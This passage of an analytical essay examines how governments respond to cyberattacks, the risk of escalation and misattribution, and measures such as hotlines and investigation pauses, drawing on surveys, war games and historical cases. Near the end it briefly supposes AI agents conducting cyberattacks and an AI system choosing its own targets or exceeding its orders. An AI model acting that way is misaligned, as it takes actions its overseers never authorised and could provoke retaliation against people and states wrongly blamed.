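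Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to the destruction of a power plant, and varied whether the attacker used hackers, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, report that people were much less willing to respond with force to a cyberattack, even when the damage was the same.

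In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack, in several ways, when both political parties agreed on who was responsible. But deaths from the attack had a larger effect on support for air strikes than party agreement did. A cyberattack that killed people could therefore create strong pressure to respond before investigators were sure whom to blame.

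A mild response may relieve some of the public pressure to use force. Shandler's *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* found in a survey experiment that launching even minor cyberattacks could satisfy voters who expected their leaders to use force. A mild response also does less harm if the government has blamed the wrong state.

*What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2021) describes six war games that Schneider analysed at the US Naval War College, held between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after they had used conventional weapons, and some feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. Fischerkeller takes this as evidence that cyberattacks are risky in a crisis. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and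 Maness, 2018) cites the same research as evidence that escalation is rare. Both readings can be right, because players who fear escalation try to avoid it. But the games are better evidence of when officials would launch a cyberattack than of how they would respond to one.

Other experiments point towards restraint less clearly. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a survey of 800 people in which respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time. This may have been the most popular of several options, but it was not a majority choice. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano use simulations and surveys with participants from the United States, Russia and Israel to argue that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis. An experimental war game in *How cyber operations can reduce escalation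 pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) supports the same view. Valeriano took part in much of this research and in collecting the incident data, so the studies are less independent than they may appear. Valeriano also acknowledged in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* (2020) that researchers knew very little about patterns of cyber escalation.

### Why a crisis may be different

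Healey and Jervis accept that governments have shown restraint but doubt that this would last through a severe crisis. Only the first of the four mechanisms they describe makes war less likely.

In calm periods, cyberattacks work as a "pressure release". After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computers. Iran did not respond with violence.

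Cyber conflict could also be the "spark" for a crisis, if attacks keep getting bolder until one does more damage than the victim will tolerate. When a crisis has some other cause, governments may "pull out the big guns" and use cyber weapons they had held back. Finally, in what Healey and Jervis call the "escalation inversion", the weapons themselves make leaders quicker to go to war. A secret way into an enemy's network may disappear with the next software update, so a government that expects to fight has a reason to use it before then. Its enemy knows this and has a reason to move first.

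Part of the evidence offered for growing boldness is the increase in military cyber staff. The US military's central cyber force had about 25 members in 1998, 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and many other countries created their own. The incident data are harder to interpret. Incidents at level four on the severity scale rose from about 53 to 115 between the last two versions of the dataset, but the newer version covers more years and its compilers searched more widely. More staff and more recorded incidents are also compatible with the first mechanism, pressure release, which requires states to hack each other.

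There is almost no direct evidence for or against the escalation inversion. Fischerkeller noted in 2021 that no two nuclear-armed equals had yet used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. India and Pakistan fought in 2025, and SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, includes that conflict among recent ones that combined cyber and information operations with fighting on land and in the air. Neither government is known to have made its main decisions because of a cyberattack.

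Chinese and American hackers might cause such a crisis without attacking anything. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, explain that a country can build and test a missile at home but must do much of the preparation for a serious cyberattack inside the enemy's network. Its hackers have to map the system and make sure they can return, as spies also do. In a crisis, a government could therefore make the mistake Acton feared in nuclear networks and strike first because of an intruder who was only spying.

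Buchanan and Cunningham examined whether the American and Chinese governments understand this danger. American policymakers recognise that a rival could mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Chinese military writers recognise that the two are hard to tell apart, but Buchanan and Cunningham found no careful discussion of how the confusion could cause escalation. They concede that the same evidence could support the view that cyber operations add no risk of their own, because leaders may see the danger and choose to avoid it. They also assume that the victim knows which state is behind an intrusion, which would be true less often if more states had powerful AI.

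### What happened when governments blamed the wrong party

In February 1998, intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. By the end of the month they had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, and in March Israeli police arrested an 18-year-old who had coached them.

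The intruders had entered unclassified systems and done little damage, so investigators had time to watch them. On 23 February Iraq also agreed to readmit inspectors, which removed the immediate reason for bombing. If the bombing had gone ahead, the intrusions might have seemed to confirm that Iraq was fighting back, but they would not have caused the bombing.

Leaders had much less time after a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów on 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and Ukraine's President Zelensky blamed Russia. If they had been right, Russia would have killed people on NATO territory.

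Poland's foreign ministry said only that the missile was Russian-made, as were many of Ukraine's. Within hours, President Biden said that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray, and the news agency withdrew its report. Radar quickly supplied the decisive evidence, and investigators of a cyberattack rarely have anything as good. It also helped in Poland's case that no more missiles followed and that several allied leaders were together at a summit in Indonesia.

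A smaller mistake followed in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Early reports said a drone had wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki, but the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* later reported that a missile from a Polish fighter jet had hit the house. The correction changed little, because the drones had still entered Polish airspace and Poland held Russia responsible for the whole incident. Poland had responded by consulting its allies, so the mistake did not lead it to use force.

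Some suspected attacks turn out not to be attacks. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many people suspected hackers. The Spanish grid operator said the next day that it had found no sign of a cyberattack on its systems, and in June a government inquiry attributed the blackout to poor voltage control. Spain was not in a military crisis, and most customers had power again by the next morning. The Israeli outage of November 2026 was a harder test because Israel had been at war with Iran that year, but it was brief and officials did not suggest an attack.

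In other cases governments acted before the facts were clear. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. Within hours the commander on the scene cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. President Johnson ordered air strikes anyway and announced them that night. Congress authorised wider use of force on 7 August. Historians now agree that the attack never happened. A real clash two days before the reported attack had made it seem plausible, and American leaders were also looking for a way to show resolve in Vietnam. As with the bombing of Kassa in 1941, the mistake mattered because leaders were already inclined to act on it.

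More time does not always resolve uncertainty about blame. India waited fifteen days after the 2025 shooting at Pahalgam before it struck Pakistan, and the two governments still disagreed about who was responsible. The anthrax letters of 2001 were still part of the case for invading Iraq more than a year later, even though nobody had shown that Iraq sent them.

### How far the record reaches

The calculation that put an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the risk from each Cold War proxy war also applies to cyberattacks. The table shows the highest chance of a military response to each attack that is consistent with a record of no military responses.

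| Kind of attack between states, 2000–2020 | Number recorded | Highest compatible chance of a military response |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 433 | 0.7% |
| Attempts to damage or destroy systems | About 46 | 6% |
| Incidents above level six in severity | 0 | No limit |

The record therefore provides good evidence about ordinary hacking but none about an attack that kills thousands. These percentages are upper limits, and the true chances may be far lower. But even a low chance per incident adds up if attacks become more frequent. The data average about 21 incidents a year. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to force, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 2 per cent. With ten times as many incidents, it would be about 19 per cent.

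China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States also account for much of the record. In a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international relations scholars, Jon Lindsay criticised the researchers for including only pairs of rivals. The states they studied have had years to learn what their rivals will tolerate, while a state that had just acquired powerful AI would have to learn this by trial and error.

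AI weakens some of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons for restraint more than others. A government with a model that can break into a well-defended office network in fifteen hours is less likely to find itself without a ready option in a crisis. If the model can find new flaws quickly, the government also loses less by revealing one. But the effects of a cyberattack would still be hard to predict, because causing lasting damage is different from breaking into an office network. Their last reason, that bombing is out of proportion to a cyberattack, depends entirely on how much harm cyberattacks do. It would still hold if they stayed mild, but the experiment by Kreps and Das suggests that the public would see them differently if they began to kill people.

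Faster attacks are also dangerous if governments let machines respond to them. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players in which some had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system and some knew their own might be vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged some to automate the decision to launch or hand it to lower commanders, which would leave less time to discover a mistake. Players who could attack the enemy's system tended to become overconfident and plan more aggressive strikes.

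There is little evidence yet on how governments respond when AI agents carry out an attack. In the two best-documented campaigns, the agents stole information and did no lasting damage. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the first, and Taiwan has not publicly blamed any government for the second. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, leave open whether AI will do more to calm cyber conflict, by repairing software and spotting intruders, or to inflame it, by helping attackers. Participants in the experiments described above were never told that an AI system had chosen its own targets or exceeded its orders. A victim told this might treat the attack as an accident, or might not believe the explanation.

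### Measures that buy time

The best evidence that hotlines help comes from a case where blame was uncertain. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 people. Israel soon admitted the attack and called it a mistake. The United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet leaders would not think the Americans were joining the war. The message could work because it explained movements the Soviet Union could see for itself.

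Denying a cyberattack over a hotline has limited value, because a guilty government would also deny it. The caller would have to offer evidence the other side could check, such as records from a server the attackers had used. Hotlines also fail when governments don't use them or don't answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. India took two days to admit publicly that it had fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, although the two countries' armies had a direct line.

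The channels are even weaker for cyber incidents. The United States and Russia agreed on a cyber hotline in 2013, which Healey and Jervis consider useful for political messages but too slow for a fast-moving crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham found in 2020 that the United States and China had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents.

Agreed periods of investigation would help governments that want to wait but fear looking weak. The Freeman Spogli Institute opinion article *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor* proposes that allies pause for 72 hours after a cyberattack before invoking collective defence, while a multinational team investigates. The allies would practise with an annual exercise about an ambiguous attack. The article offers no evidence that this would work. Three days would have been enough to correct the first reports from Poland and to rule out the most obvious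 signs of hacking in Spain, but not to investigate Solar Sunrise, which took weeks, or the malware attack on the 2018 Olympics. The pause would apply only to the alliance, so the victim could still retaliate alone.

Past cases give some support for longer inquiries, with an important exception. When the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, South Korea waited 55 days for the findings of a team that included American, British, Australian and Swedish experts. The team blamed a North Korean torpedo, and South Korea responded by cutting trade. The exception is the American battleship *Maine*, which exploded in Havana harbour in 1898. A naval inquiry took over a month to conclude that a mine had sunk it, and the United States went to war with Spain within weeks. Later studies disagree about the cause, and a prominent one in 1976 pointed to a coal fire on board. The American inquiry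 had no neutral members, and much of the public already wanted war. The foreign experts in South Korea probably made the finding more credible, but fear of a second Korean War may have done more to restrain the government.

Graded statements of confidence can help a government match its response to what it knows. Suppose that a response brings some gain if the suspect is guilty and some cost if it is innocent. The government should respond only if

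probability of guilt > cost if innocent / (cost if innocent + gain if guilty)

Expelling diplomats makes sense when the probability of guilt is above 0.33, if it would bring a gain of 2 when the suspect is guilty and a loss of 1 when it is not. For an air strike with a gain of 10 or a loss of 40, the probability would have to be above 0.8. The probability of 0.71 in the earlier example, where investigators found tools that anyone could imitate, would justify expelling diplomats but not bombing. A statement that named the suspect without giving the probability would not show which response was justified.

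Polish officials similarly called the missile "Russian-made", which told the public what they knew without saying who had fired it. There is little direct evidence that such wording restrains governments. The experiment by Kreps and Das offers some indirect support, since people were less eager to retaliate when the parties disagreed about the culprit. But this effect also gives a guilty state a reason to spread doubt.

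Healey and Singh warn that when a state responds long after an attack, its rival may not connect the two events and may mistake the response for a new attack. The state should therefore explain its response, which is difficult if the evidence is secret or the response is covert.

Better protection also gives governments more time to decide how to respond, as Schelling argued about missiles. Healey and Jervis want states to protect a small core of nuclear forces, satellites and warning systems well enough that no cyberattack could disable all of it. For countries without nuclear weapons, spare transformers and hospital generators could provide some of that time.
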